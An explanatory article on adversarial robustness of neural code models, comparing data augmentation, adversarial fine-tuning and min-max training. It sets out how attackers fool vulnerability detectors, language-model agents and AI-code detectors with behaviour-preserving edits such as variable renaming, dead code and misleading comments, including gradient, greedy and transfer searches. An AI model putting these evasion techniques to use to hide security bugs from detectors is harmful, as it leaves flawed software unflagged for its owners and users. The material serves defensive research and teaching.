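# Data Augmentation, Adversarial Fine-Tuning and Adversarial Training as Defences for Neural Code Models

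## What does an attack on a code model change?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Programmers use such models to find security bugs, suggest names and search large collections of code. Many of these models can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one after an edit that doesn't change the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable. Researchers call a deliberate search for such an edit an adversarial attack. The main defences change how the model learns, either by adding edited programs to its training data or by attacking the model throughout training.

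Three tasks come up repeatedly in this research. In vulnerability detection, the model labels a function as vulnerable or not vulnerable. In method naming, it predicts a function's name from its body. In code search, it scores many functions against a request in plain English and returns the one with the highest score.

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, sorts the models into three groups. Some are fairly small networks trained for one task, such as code2vec, which predicts method names. Others, such as CodeBERT, are first trained on a large body of code and then fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular task. The rest are general-purpose language models such as GPT-4. All of them turn a program's names, keywords and symbols into numbers and compute their answers from those numbers. A variable's name can therefore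 affect a model's answer, even though it doesn't affect what the program does when it runs.

### One function, three edits

The C function below prints a greeting. It has a security bug because it copies the whole name into `buf`, which holds 16 characters, without checking the length.

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    int len = strlen(name);
    memcpy(buf, name, len + 1);
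    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

A name of 16 characters or more overflows `buf` and overwrites the memory next to it. A vulnerability detector should flag the function, a naming model should output `greet` or a similar name, and a search for "print a greeting" should return the function.

Here is the function with `len` renamed:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    int total = strlen(name);
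    memcpy(buf, name, total + 1);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

With dead code added, meaning code that never runs:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    int len = strlen(name);
    if (0) { puts("done"); }
    memcpy(buf, name, len + 1);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

And with a comment added, in this case a false one:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
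    int len = strlen(name);  /* length checked */
    memcpy(buf, name, len + 1);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

All three versions print the same greeting and overflow on the same names. Such edits, which change a program's text but not its behaviour, are called semantics-preserving transformations. Asgari and colleagues counted 121 of them in the literature. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the studies and dead code in 64.5%, while fewer than 10% of the studies changed comments.

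### When the right answer stays the same

If an edit preserves a function's behaviour, a vulnerable function is still vulnerable, and a function that matches a search request still matches it. But the correct answer can change when the task is about what was edited. Renaming the variable `len` to `total` changes the correct answer for a model that predicts variable names, and renaming the function `greet` changes it for a model that predicts method names.

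An edit can also change a program's behaviour without changing the correct label. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, studied models that predict the type of each expression, such as number or string. They allowed edits that change behaviour but keep the types the same, such as replacing the number 2 with 7, and called these edits label-preserving. For any task, the requirement is that an edit preserves the label, and preserving behaviour is one common way to ensure this.

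The edits are also easy to get wrong. A renaming that misses one occurrence of the variable breaks the program, as Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, and so does a new name that collides with an old one (renaming `len` to `buf` when `buf` is already in use, for example). Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, applied 39 published transformations to real C and C++ functions, inspected up to 20 results for each, and found that 23 of the 39 changed the program's behaviour. This matters for any reported attack because a detector that changes its answer to "not vulnerable" is correct if the edit happened to repair the bug.

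Researchers vary in how carefully they check that their edits leave a program working as before. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tried to compile a subset of their edited functions and found that 90.9% of the renamed ones still compiled. They do not claim to have proved that behaviour stayed the same. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt each edited program, ran its test suite and confirmed that an input known to trigger the bug still did so.

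### The permitted set

Researchers define what an attacker may do by fixing a set of allowed variants in advance. For a program x, this permitted set, S(x), contains every variant that the attacker is assumed able to produce. If x is `greet`, S(x) might contain every consistent renaming of its variables, or every version with one dead statement added, or every combination of the two. S(x) also contains x itself, since the attacker may leave the program unchanged.

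The idea comes from research on images, where an attacker may typically shift each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, observe that no edit to a program is imperceptible in this way, so they limit the attacker to edits that preserve the program's behaviour. The attacker also cannot keep making an edit smaller, because nothing lies halfway between `len` and `total`. Bielik and Vechev add that one such discrete edit disturbs a model far more than a slight shift in a pixel. In their example, renaming the parameter `hex` to `color` makes a model mispredict the types of both the parameter and a function called on it.

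Researchers have to judge which edited programs belong in S(x). Ramakrishnan and colleagues allow added print statements, although strictly speaking these change a program's output. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) allows only one renamed variable or one unused declaration, to keep the edited program close to the original. Even modest rules produce enormous sets. With a vocabulary of 10,000 names, the three variables of `greet` (`name`, `buf` and `len`) can be renamed in roughly 10,000³ ways, or a trillion, which is too many to try.

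### How an attack searches

An attacker who cannot try every possible change needs a way to measure progress, usually the loss. The loss, written L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a model with weights θ does on program x when the right answer is y. For a classifier, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. If the right answer for `greet` is "vulnerable", the loss is about 0.02 when a detector gives that answer a probability of 0.98, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.10.

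Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small over a set of labelled programs:

minimise over θ: the average of L(θ, x, y)

It does so by gradient descent. The gradient tells, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss; training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. An attack turns this around. It holds the weights fixed and changes the program:

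maximise over x′ in S(x): L(θ, x′, y)

A variant x′ on which the model errs, although it was right on x, is an adversarial example.

An attacker who knows the weights can use gradients here too. Yefet and colleagues represent a variable's name as a list of 0s with a single 1 at the name's place in the vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to that list estimates how much the loss would rise if each other name in the vocabulary replaced the current one. The attack picks the name with the largest estimated rise, renames the variable everywhere, runs the model to see whether the answer has changed, and repeats the process if it has not. To aim for a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead. In their best-known example, code2vec correctly named a Java method `sort` with 98.54% probability. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction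 to `contains`, at 99.97%, and adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the original method changed it to `escape`.

An attacker without the weights can still submit variants and watch the scores. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes a greedy version that lists candidate names for each variable, tries them all, keeps the single substitution that lowers the model's score the most, and repeats with the remaining variables. This search takes many more runs of the model than a gradient search, but it works on any model that returns a score.

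Edits can change a code model's predictions even without a search for the most damaging ones. Hort and colleagues applied the 16 transformations that passed their inspection to functions from Devign, and the predictions of two fine-tuned detectors changed in 49% of cases. Devign contains 27,318 C and C++ functions labelled vulnerable or not, in nearly equal numbers. Both detectors were only 63% to 65% accurate before the edits, so many of their original predictions may have been little better than guesses.

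Stronger systems suffer as well. Zhu and colleagues tested agents, language models that can run tools and work in many steps, on finding an input that crashes a program. For GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, the mean success rate was 63.3% on the original code, 49.7% after standard edits such as renaming and dead code, and 36.8% after edits modelled on real development work, such as moving repeated statements into a helper function. (They had picked tasks that this same agent could solve, so the 63.3% is no guide to its general ability. Their purpose was also the reverse of the usual one: they want to protect software by making it harder for hostile agents to analyse.)

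Edits chosen by a deliberate search do much more harm than random ones, so a model that withstands random edits may still be easy to attack. When Sun and colleagues put random tokens in a comment, a detector missed 13.2% of the vulnerabilities it had previously caught. When they chose the tokens by a gradient search, it missed 91.5%. Renaming shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured method naming by F1, a score out of 100 for how well the predicted name matches the true one. Renaming one local variable at random lowered a standard model's score of 37.8 by 0.3 points, while choosing the new name by gradient lowered it by 2.2.

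### Three kinds of attacker

Once someone has trained a model to resist attacks, it matters a great deal which model the attacker ran the search on.

The weakest attacker uses a stored attack, which replays existing adversarial examples instead of searching for new ones. The examples were made against the model before it was defended, or against some other model. Stored attacks are a popular test because they take little compute, but their examples exploit the mistakes of a different model from the one being tested.

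A stronger attacker works on a substitute, either a model they train to imitate the target or one they can download and expect to behave similarly. They search S(x) on the substitute, with full access to its gradients, and submit the results to the real target. Sun and colleagues optimised text on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the same text also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. At least one of their five kinds of edit hid 87% of the vulnerabilities that GPT-4o had caught.

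In an adaptive attack, the strongest kind, the attacker knows how the defence works and searches for adversarial examples against the defended model itself. The attacker may not need the model's weights, since repeated queries can be enough. In *ALIBI* (2026), an attack that adds only comments, the attacker can choose from ten comment styles and has up to five rounds of refinement. Knowledge of the defence matters as much as access to the model. Yefet and colleagues tested filters that mask suspicious variable names before the model reads the code, but they assumed that the attacker could see the model and not the filter. An adaptive attacker would look for names that pass the filter.

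Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, divide attackers by what they know (the weights, similar training data, or only the answers to queries). An attacker's knowledge is related to the strength of a test but doesn't determine it, since someone who knows the weights fully can still run a weak test by replaying old examples.

Testing a model against a weaker attacker gives only a lower limit on its vulnerability. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, attacks transferred from the substitute model made the detector CodeAstra miss 95.0% of the vulnerabilities it had caught, and searching for attacks on CodeAstra directly raised that to 99.88%. GPT-5-mini did far better than the other models, at 44%, but it could only be tested with transferred attacks, so its true vulnerability may be higher.

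### Keeping score

Nearly every experiment measures clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is performance on unmodified programs. Attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs on which the attack makes the model err. It includes only correctly handled inputs because otherwise a vulnerability that the detector misses even without an attack would count as a successful attack.

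The detection rate on unmodified code and the attack success rate each mean little alone. CodeAstra caught 3,454 of 5,000 vulnerable functions in the unmodified test set, a respectable 69%, but only four after the attack search used the model's own weights. A detector that labels every function vulnerable has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

Comparing two defences by attack success rate can also mislead, because the rate is measured only on the inputs each model handles correctly before the attack. Suppose one model is right on 90 of 100 programs and the attack succeeds on half of those, leaving 45 correct answers. If a second model is right on only 60 and the attack succeeds on 30% of those, its attack success rate is much lower, but it is left with only 42 correct answers.

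## What do data augmentation and adversarial fine-tuning do?

Data augmentation adds edited programs to a model's training data, each with the right answer attached. If `greet` is in the training set with the label "vulnerable", a copy with `len` renamed to `total` is added with the same label, and the model learns to give both the same answer. Adversarial fine-tuning does this to a model that has already been trained. An attack finds edited programs that fool the model, and the model then trains briefly on those programs with the right answers attached.

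### The objective

Call the original training set D and the set of added programs A. Training now looks for weights that make the following total small:

minimise over θ: (sum of L(θ, x, y) over D) + (sum of L(θ, x′, y) over A)

Each x′ in A is an edited version of some program x in D and keeps x's correct answer y. The only change to training is that gradient descent runs on a longer list of programs.

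Suppose a detector gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.98 for `greet` but only 0.10 for the copy that uses `total`. The losses are about 0.02 and 2.3, so the copy affects the next weight update far more. After some training, the detector gives the copy a probability of 0.95, its loss falls to about 0.05, and it loses most of that influence. Now suppose that renaming `len` to `idx` still lowers the probability to 0.10. That version isn't in A, so its loss isn't included in the total. The detector may still improve on it by relying less on variable names in general, but the objective doesn't require this.

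The proportion of edited programs matters too, because every program counts equally in the sum. In the studies below, the proportion ranges from about 5% to 100%.

Anyone using this objective has to decide whether to choose the edited programs at random or with an attack, and whether to train a new model or continue training an existing one.

### Adding random edits

The simplest procedure involves no attack:

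1. Pick a random edit for each training program, such as a renaming or a piece of dead code.
2. Add the edited program to the training set with the original label.
3. Train as usual on the combined set.

One can also draw new random edits on every pass through the data. The model then trains on more variants, but the draw does not depend on its weights, so the variants with the highest loss are no more likely to be chosen than any others.

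The edits don't have to produce working programs. *Boosting Source Code Learning with Text-Oriented Data Augmentation* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 ways of augmenting code, seven of which came from research on English text. One of the seven, random deletion, can remove the word `in` from a Python loop. Another swaps two statements, which in `greet` could leave `memcpy` using `len` before the line that declares it. Programs like these lie outside S(x), and in bug detection the edit can make the label wrong. Two more of the seven don't produce a program, because they blend the lists of numbers that represent two programs, say 70% of one and 30% of the other, and blend the labels in the same proportion.

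Dong and colleagues trained 4,560 models on four tasks: finding bugs, recognising which problem a program solves, identifying its author and spotting duplicated code. One of the blending methods raised accuracy by up to 8.74%. Protection against attacks improved much less. The best method, random deletion, lowered the attack success rate by 5.67%, which Dong and colleagues call a limited improvement. This drop is evidence about new attacks only if the search for adversarial examples was rerun on each trained model, and the figure alone doesn't show whether it was. Augmentation helped more when training data was scarce, improving robustness by up to 38.47%.

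Random edits can also supply the data for fine-tuning. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) edited the English requests given to language models that write code, not the code itself. Their edits included typing errors, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back. They started from 30,087 pairs of requests and answers, fine-tuned six base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters (counting one model twice, at two levels of numerical precision), and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with automatic tests.

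They also fine-tuned each model on the original, unedited requests, to separate the effect of the edits from that of fine-tuning itself. The table gives the average share of problems solved at the first attempt. The last column averages each model's relative drop, the fraction of its original score that it loses on edited requests.

| Model | Original requests | Edited requests | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
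| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on original requests | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned on edited requests | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Fine-tuning of any kind produced most of the improvement. Training on edited requests raised the score on edited requests by only half a percentage point and lowered the score on the original ones by one point. The relative drop therefore shrank from 12.8% to 8.2% partly because the score on the original requests was lower. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. CodeLlama-7B solved 29.3% of the edited problems after training on edited requests, against 25.4% after training on the originals, while DeepSeek-Coder fell from 45.2% to 42.4%.

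Liu and colleagues also varied the share of edited requests in the training data and found the best balance at 50% to 70%, where the models performed almost as well on original requests and better on edited ones. Although they describe an attacker who sends requests to the model and looks for harmful variations, they chose their test edits in advance, without consulting any model. The results therefore apply to careless or varied wording and don't measure resistance to a deliberate search.

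### Attacking a model and training a new one

An attack can pick out edits that the model currently gets wrong, so that A contains fewer programs the model already handles. The procedure then becomes:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Run an attack on it, starting from programs in the training set.
3. Add the resulting adversarial examples to the training set with their right labels.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the larger set.

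Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, followed these steps with an attack that only renames things. Their models read C and C++ programs and had to identify which of 104 programming exercises each one solved. The attack, called the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier or MHM, picks one of the program's names at random, picks a random replacement, and checks how the model's probability for the right answer changes. If p is the probability before the renaming and p′ the probability after it, the attack computes

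(1 − p′) / (1 − p)

and keeps the renaming if the ratio is above 1. If the ratio is below 1, the attack keeps the renaming with a probability equal to the ratio. A renaming that lowers the model's probability from 0.98 to 0.90 has a ratio of 0.10/0.02, or 5, so it always stays. The reverse change has a ratio of 0.2 and stays one time in five. Accepting an occasional step backwards helps the search get out of dead ends.

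One example suggests why renaming works so well. A program about prime numbers used a variable called `sushu`, Chinese for "prime number", and renaming it to `maxindex` made the model choose a different exercise. The model had apparently learned to recognise the exercise partly from the name. Adding renamed copies to the training data weakens that association, because the same label then appears with unrelated names.

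Zhang and colleagues added 2,000 adversarial examples to a training set of 38,924 programs, so about 5% of the new set was edited programs. They trained new models on this set and ran the MHM attack again. The attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 46.4% for an LSTM, a network that reads the code as a sequence, and from 92.1% to 54.7% for ASTNN, which reads the program's syntax tree. Clean accuracy barely changed, going from 92.9% to 94.0% for the LSTM and from 98.2% to 98.1% for ASTNN. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives a rough estimate of the share of programs each model still gets right under attack. By that estimate, the LSTM rose from 27% to 50% and ASTNN from 8% to 44%.

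The gains are large, and because the search targeted the new models, they are better evidence than a replay of the old examples would have been. But the attack still succeeded about half the time, and it was the same attack that had supplied the training examples. When Zhang and colleagues tried adding between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, the larger sets tended to make the models more robust but, past a certain point, less accurate on unmodified programs.

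Vahdat Pour, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding*, compared an attack with random edits, which are easy to make, on code2vec, code2seq and CodeBERT. They edited each training program once at random, five times at random, or with the attack, a guided search. The search makes many slightly damaged copies of the network, for instance by adding noise to its weights, and counts how many give a different answer from the original network for a program. If many do, the network's answer is fragile. The search keeps the programs with the most fragile answers, edits the others again and repeats the process.

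They then trained new models on the original and edited programs together and tested them on edited test programs. Averaged over the tasks, one random edit per program improved scores on these tests by 3.11%, five random edits by 6.39%, and the guided search by 23.05%. All three methods lowered the average score on unmodified programs. The guided search lowered it the least, by 7.63%, compared with 12.32% for one random edit.

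The guided search looks far better on these numbers, but both models scored much higher on edited code than on the original code. After training with guided edits, code2vec scored 36.1 out of 100 for method naming on the original test programs and 53.1 on the guided edits of the same programs. Code2seq scored 41.2 and 56.2. A model that had only learned to ignore the edits would score about the same on both. The gap suggests that the models had picked up clues from the edits themselves, since the same search produced both the training and the test edits. The test programs were also fixed in advance, so Vahdat Pour and colleagues didn't measure how the retrained models would do against a new search.

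Training from scratch is also slow. Doubling the data increased code2seq's training time from four days to eight, while generating the guided edits took about ten hours per model.

### Attacking a model and fine-tuning it

Fine-tuning avoids most of that work because it starts from the model under attack and keeps what it has already learned. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to improve CodeGPTSensor, a detector meant to classify code as written by a person or by a language model. Small edits could reverse the detector's classification. For example, it classified a Java method as machine-written with 99.99% confidence, but rewriting the method's `for` loop as a `while` loop changed the result to human-written with 99.90% confidence.

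They produced the improved detector, CodeGPTSensor+, as follows:

1. Train the detector on the original data.
2. Choose 10% of the training programs at random and attack the detector with each of them.
3. Keep the first edited version that changes the detector's answer. If none does, keep the one that lowers the probability of the right answer the most.
4. Mix original and adversarial programs in a ratio of 70 to 30.
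5. Continue training the same detector on this mixture for one pass.

If each adversarial program appears once, the mixture is about a third the size of the original training set. It includes original programs because a model fine-tuned on adversarial examples alone could get worse at ordinary code.

The attack, called MIST, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 30 edited versions of a program, combines the renamings from pairs of them, makes further random changes and selects the best. The changes are renamings or small restructurings, such as turning `x += y` into `x = x + y`. Selection is based on how far each version lowers the detector's probability for the right answer, how close the new names are in meaning to the old ones, and how many characters have changed.

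Fine-tuning left accuracy on the original test programs almost unchanged, at 97.0% for Java and 99.2% for Python. On test programs edited by MIST, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 94.4% for Java and from 26.0% to 96.9% for Python.

These improvements are much larger than those of Zhang and colleagues, but the test was easier because both versions of the detector faced the same stored set of edited programs. Yin and colleagues report that new MIST attacks succeeded against the original detector on 53.8% of Java programs and 60.2% of Python programs, but give no such figure for CodeGPTSensor+. CodeGPTSensor+ scored 94.4% and 96.9% on the stored set, so it had learned to handle this kind of edited program, but a search against its new weights might find others that still fool it.

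A second experiment compared MIST with three earlier attacks. Half of the test programs were used to make adversarial examples for fine-tuning, and the other half to make examples for testing, which were kept only if they had fooled the original model. Accuracy was generally highest when the same attack had produced both the training and the test examples. Fine-tuning on one attack's examples sometimes also protected against another attack. After fine-tuning on MIST's examples, CodeGPTSensor correctly classified 96.1% of the Python examples from another attack, MOAA.

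The original model scores zero on such a test because the test contains only examples it got wrong. Any model that makes different mistakes will score above zero, even if it is just as easy to attack. A fair comparison would therefore include a model given the same amount of extra training on unedited programs. Liu and colleagues included one for their language models.

### The training set stops responding

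The procedures above choose the edited programs before the training that is meant to fix the model's mistakes. The attack in step 2 is run against the model as it is at that point, and the resulting examples stay the same while training changes the weights. By the end of training, the model may handle all of these examples correctly but be fooled by other members of S(x) that it used to get right or that the attack never tried.

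Someone could attack the fine-tuned model, add the new adversarial examples to the training set and train again. The training set would then contain examples from attacks on two versions of the model. The more often the attack runs, and the less training happens between runs, the closer this comes to min-max training, in which the search for adversarial examples continues as the weights change. Running the attack only once, before fine-tuning, is furthest from min-max training.

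### What papers mean by "adversarial training"

Many papers on code models use "adversarial training" for a single round of attack followed by training. The term had a narrower meaning in earlier research on images. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for image classifiers. They kept a pool of these examples in the training data and continually replaced some with new ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) used the term "adversarial training" for making new examples against the current weights throughout training.

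Zhang and colleagues cite the 2015 paper for its attack method, but they define adversarial training differently and give no source for their definition. They add adversarial examples to the training set once and then train a new model on it, without continually renewing the examples as the 2015 paper does. They call this "similar to data augmentation".

Yin and colleagues use "adversarial training" in their title but call their procedure "adversarial fine-tuning", a strategy they credit to *A comparative study of adversarial training methods for neural models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Yefet and colleagues had earlier treated adversarial training and adversarial fine-tuning as separate defences. Liu and colleagues relate their fine-tuning on random edits to "adversarial training principles", but list "adversarial training schedules" among the things they did not try.

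The names are therefore a poor guide to what each study did:

| Study | Its name for the defence | Source of the edits | Starting point | Attack run again on the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Adversarial training | Attack | New model | Yes |
| Vahdat Pour and colleagues | Retraining | Random or guided search | New model | No, fixed test programs |
| Yin and colleagues | Adversarial training, adversarial fine-tuning | Attack | Trained detector | No, stored examples |
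| Dong and colleagues | Data augmentation | Random edits and blending | New or pre-trained model | Not settled by the reported rate |
| Liu and colleagues | Perturbation-aware fine-tuning | Random edits to requests | Pre-trained model | No attack, fixed test requests |

The term "fine-tuning" is also confusing, because it only means that training starts from a pre-trained model. Anyone adapting a model such as CodeBERT to vulnerability detection will normally fine-tune it. If they generate adversarial examples once and fine-tune on those, they are doing adversarial fine-tuning in the sense used here. If they search for new examples against the current weights throughout fine-tuning, they are doing min-max training, even though they started from a pre-trained model. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, trained from scratch but on a fixed set of examples.

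## What does min-max adversarial training do differently?

Min-max training minimizes the model's loss on only the most damaging variant of each program, so it keeps attacking the model to find that variant as the weights change.

### The objective

Min-max training looks for weights that make the following average small:

minimise over θ: the average over D of [ the maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

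The part in brackets is the inner maximisation. It is the highest loss that any permitted variant of a program x reaches under the weights θ, and finding it is the same problem the attacker faces. The outer part is ordinary training, but it uses each program's highest loss instead of its usual loss.

Any variant in S(x) can affect the min-max objective, because the objective uses whichever variant currently has the highest loss. The data augmentation objective instead depends on a fixed list of added programs.

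In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established this objective in deep learning, using image classifiers. They trace the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1945 about minimising the maximum risk. Two papers from 2015 had already considered versions of the objective for neural networks, but only with one-step attacks. The 2015 method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also fits the objective, since it quickly but roughly approximates the inner maximisation.

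Two groups adapted the objective to code in 2020. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained method-naming models, with S(x) containing every program that a single edit could produce. They allowed eight types of edit, such as renaming a variable or wrapping the function in a `try` block. Bielik and Vechev combined min-max training with an option for the model to give no answer when unsure.

### One training round

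Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a university lecture course, sets out the training loop. Applied to programs, one round goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of training programs.
2. For each program, keep the weights fixed and search S(x) for the variant with the highest loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at each variant found, with respect to the weights.
4. Average these gradients and move the weights one small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
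5. Go back to step 1 with the new weights and another batch.

Without the search in step 2, this would be ordinary training. The search also takes most of the computation. In one experiment, Mądry and colleagues used an attack that takes seven gradient steps on each image, so every weight update needed about eight gradient computations instead of one.

Searching through programs is slower still, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues simplified the round to make it practical. Instead of rerunning the attack for every batch, they reran it after each full pass through the training data for one type of model, and after every two passes for another, code2seq. They also used whichever type of edit gave the highest loss over the whole batch, rather than picking the worst type for each program. The model could therefore train on a variant of a program that was no longer the worst one, or never had been.

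They changed the objective as well, to protect clean accuracy. Their training loss for each program was

0.4 × (loss on the original program) + 0.6 × (loss on the variant the attack found)

They chose the 0.4 by trying several values. A higher value would favour clean accuracy, and a lower one robustness.

### A detector with three names

A very small model is enough to show how the two methods come apart. Suppose a detector reads `greet`, which is vulnerable, and computes a score

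s = 1 + w(name)

Here "name" is whatever the function calls its variable `len`, and w(name) is a weight that the detector has learned for that name. The 1 stands for everything else in the function, and the rest of the training data keeps it fixed. The detector flags the function as vulnerable when s is positive. Its loss is

ln(1 + e^(−s))

which is minus the logarithm of the probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), that it gives to "vulnerable".

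The permitted names are `len`, `safe` and `ok`. The detector has learned to associate `safe` and `ok` with careful code, so their weights are −3 and −2.5, while `len` has a weight of 0. A fourth name, `valid`, has a weight of −2, but it isn't in S(x).

| Name | Weight at the start | Loss at the start | Loss after one round of fine-tuning | Loss after min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `len` | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
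| `safe` | −3 | 2.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| `ok` | −2.5 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.31 |
| `valid` (not permitted) | −2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

An attack on the original detector picks `safe`, the name with the highest loss. Fine-tuning on that example raises w(`safe`) to 0, so the name no longer affects the score. The stored attack now fails, but a new attack picks `ok`, and the detector misses the bug again. Replaying only the stored attack would therefore make the detector look repaired, although the worst loss has fallen only from 2.13 to 1.70.

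Min-max training runs that new attack itself. It finds `ok`, raises its weight to 0 as well, and brings the worst loss down to 0.31. The loss with the original name is also 0.31, so the worst loss can't go lower while the weight of `len` stays at 0.

Both detectors still miss the bug when the variable is called `valid`. Neither method searched for that name, because it lies outside S(x).

In this detector every name has its own weight, so repairing one name doesn't affect the others. A real network shares many weights across all names. Repairing `safe` might therefore also fix `ok`, or make some other name more harmful, and we could only find out by running a new attack.

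Real training also doesn't repair a name in one go. For this loss, the gradient with respect to w(name) is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the detector gives to "vulnerable". With a step size of 1, each update adds 1 − p to the weight of the name that the attack found. The first six rounds go as follows:

| Round | Name found by the attack | Its loss | Its weight before and after the update |
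|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `safe` | 2.13 | −3.00 → −2.12 |
| 2 | `ok` | 1.70 | −2.50 → −1.68 |
| 3 | `safe` | 1.40 | −2.12 → −1.37 |
| 4 | `ok` | 1.09 | −1.68 → −1.02 |
| 5 | `safe` | 0.89 | −1.37 → −0.78 |
| 6 | `ok` | 0.70 | −1.02 → −0.51 |

The attack alternates between the two names because each update on one leaves the other with the highest loss. After the sixth round, both scores are positive and the detector flags the function under all three permitted names. Six updates on `safe` alone would have left the loss for `ok` at 1.70.

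### Why a step against one variant lowers the maximum

Each update uses the gradient at a single variant, but the objective is a maximum over all of S(x). It isn't obvious that lowering the loss on one variant lowers the maximum, since another variant could take its place. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s. Write the worst loss for a program as

f(θ) = the maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y)

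If exactly one variant, x\*, has the highest loss, then under mild conditions the gradient of f is the gradient of L at x\*:

∇f(θ) = ∇L(θ, x\*, y)

A small enough step that lowers the loss on x\* therefore lowers the worst loss too.

The reason is easiest to see when S(x) is finite, as it is for a limited set of renamings. At the start of the example, the loss for `safe` is 0.43 higher than the loss for `ok`. Any change of weights that moves each loss by less than half that gap keeps the loss for `safe` the highest. So f equals the loss for `safe` close to the current weights, and the two have the same gradient there.

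The argument applies only to small steps. In round 1, the loss for `safe` falls by 0.73, from 2.13 to 1.40, but the worst loss falls by only 0.43, because `ok` then has the highest loss, 1.70.

The theorem also requires a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. Many networks contain units that break this condition at isolated points, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never reach these points.

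Two other requirements cause more trouble: the worst variant has to be unique, and the search has to find it.

### When several variants tie

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to argue in an appendix that, when several variants tie for the worst loss, the gradient at any one of them gives a direction that lowers f. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves this with a counterexample, showing that such a step can raise the worst loss, however small the step.

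Cevher, who worked on that paper, uses a simple function to show the problem. In a version with two variants and one weight θ, the loss is θ on the first variant and −θ on the second, so the worst loss is |θ|. (A real loss wouldn't be negative, but adding a constant to both wouldn't affect the example.) At θ = 0 the two variants tie. The gradient at the first variant is 1, so a training step on that variant lowers θ, say to −0.1. The loss on the first variant falls to −0.1, but the loss on the second rises to 0.1, which is now the worst loss.

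The original proof showed that f rises when the weights move along the gradient, and concluded that f must fall when they move the opposite way. At a corner like the one in |θ|, the function rises in both directions. The full version of Danskin's theorem allows for this. For a step in direction d, it gives the rate of change of f as

the maximum, over all tied variants x\*, of d · ∇L(θ, x\*, y)

To be sure of lowering f, the step has to lower the loss on every tied variant at once.

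Exact ties may be rare, but min-max training tends to produce near-ties, because it keeps lowering the loss of the worst variant until another variant's loss is about as high. The losses for `safe` and `ok` draw closer this way. A tie is harmless in that example, because updating one name doesn't change the other's loss, and the next round lowers that one. In a network that shares weights between names, the update could raise the other name's loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) raises the same concern about models that read ordinary text, where a training step against one adversarial example may leave the model less robust to others.

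Latorre and colleagues proposed combining the gradients from several adversarial examples to find a direction that lowers the worst loss. On small photographs, their method increased robustness faster early in training. But the usual method, which uses one example per image, did better on networks built from certain common components, and they could not explain why. Cevher concludes in his lecture notes that the flaw doesn't seem to matter in practice. So the theorem gives a good reason to expect min-max training to work, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

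### When the search misses the worst variant

Danskin's theorem applies to the variant with the highest loss in S(x), but no search through a trillion renamings is guaranteed to find it. Mądry and colleagues partly address this by applying the theorem to S′, the part of S(x) in which the variant found does have the highest loss. The step therefore still lowers the highest loss within S′.

This answer is weak because S′ may leave out the variants that matter. Suppose the search in the three-name example never tries `ok`. Min-max training then repairs `safe`, finds nothing else to fix, and stops with the loss for `ok` at 1.70. Although it reruns the attack in every round, it produces the same detector as a single round of fine-tuning.

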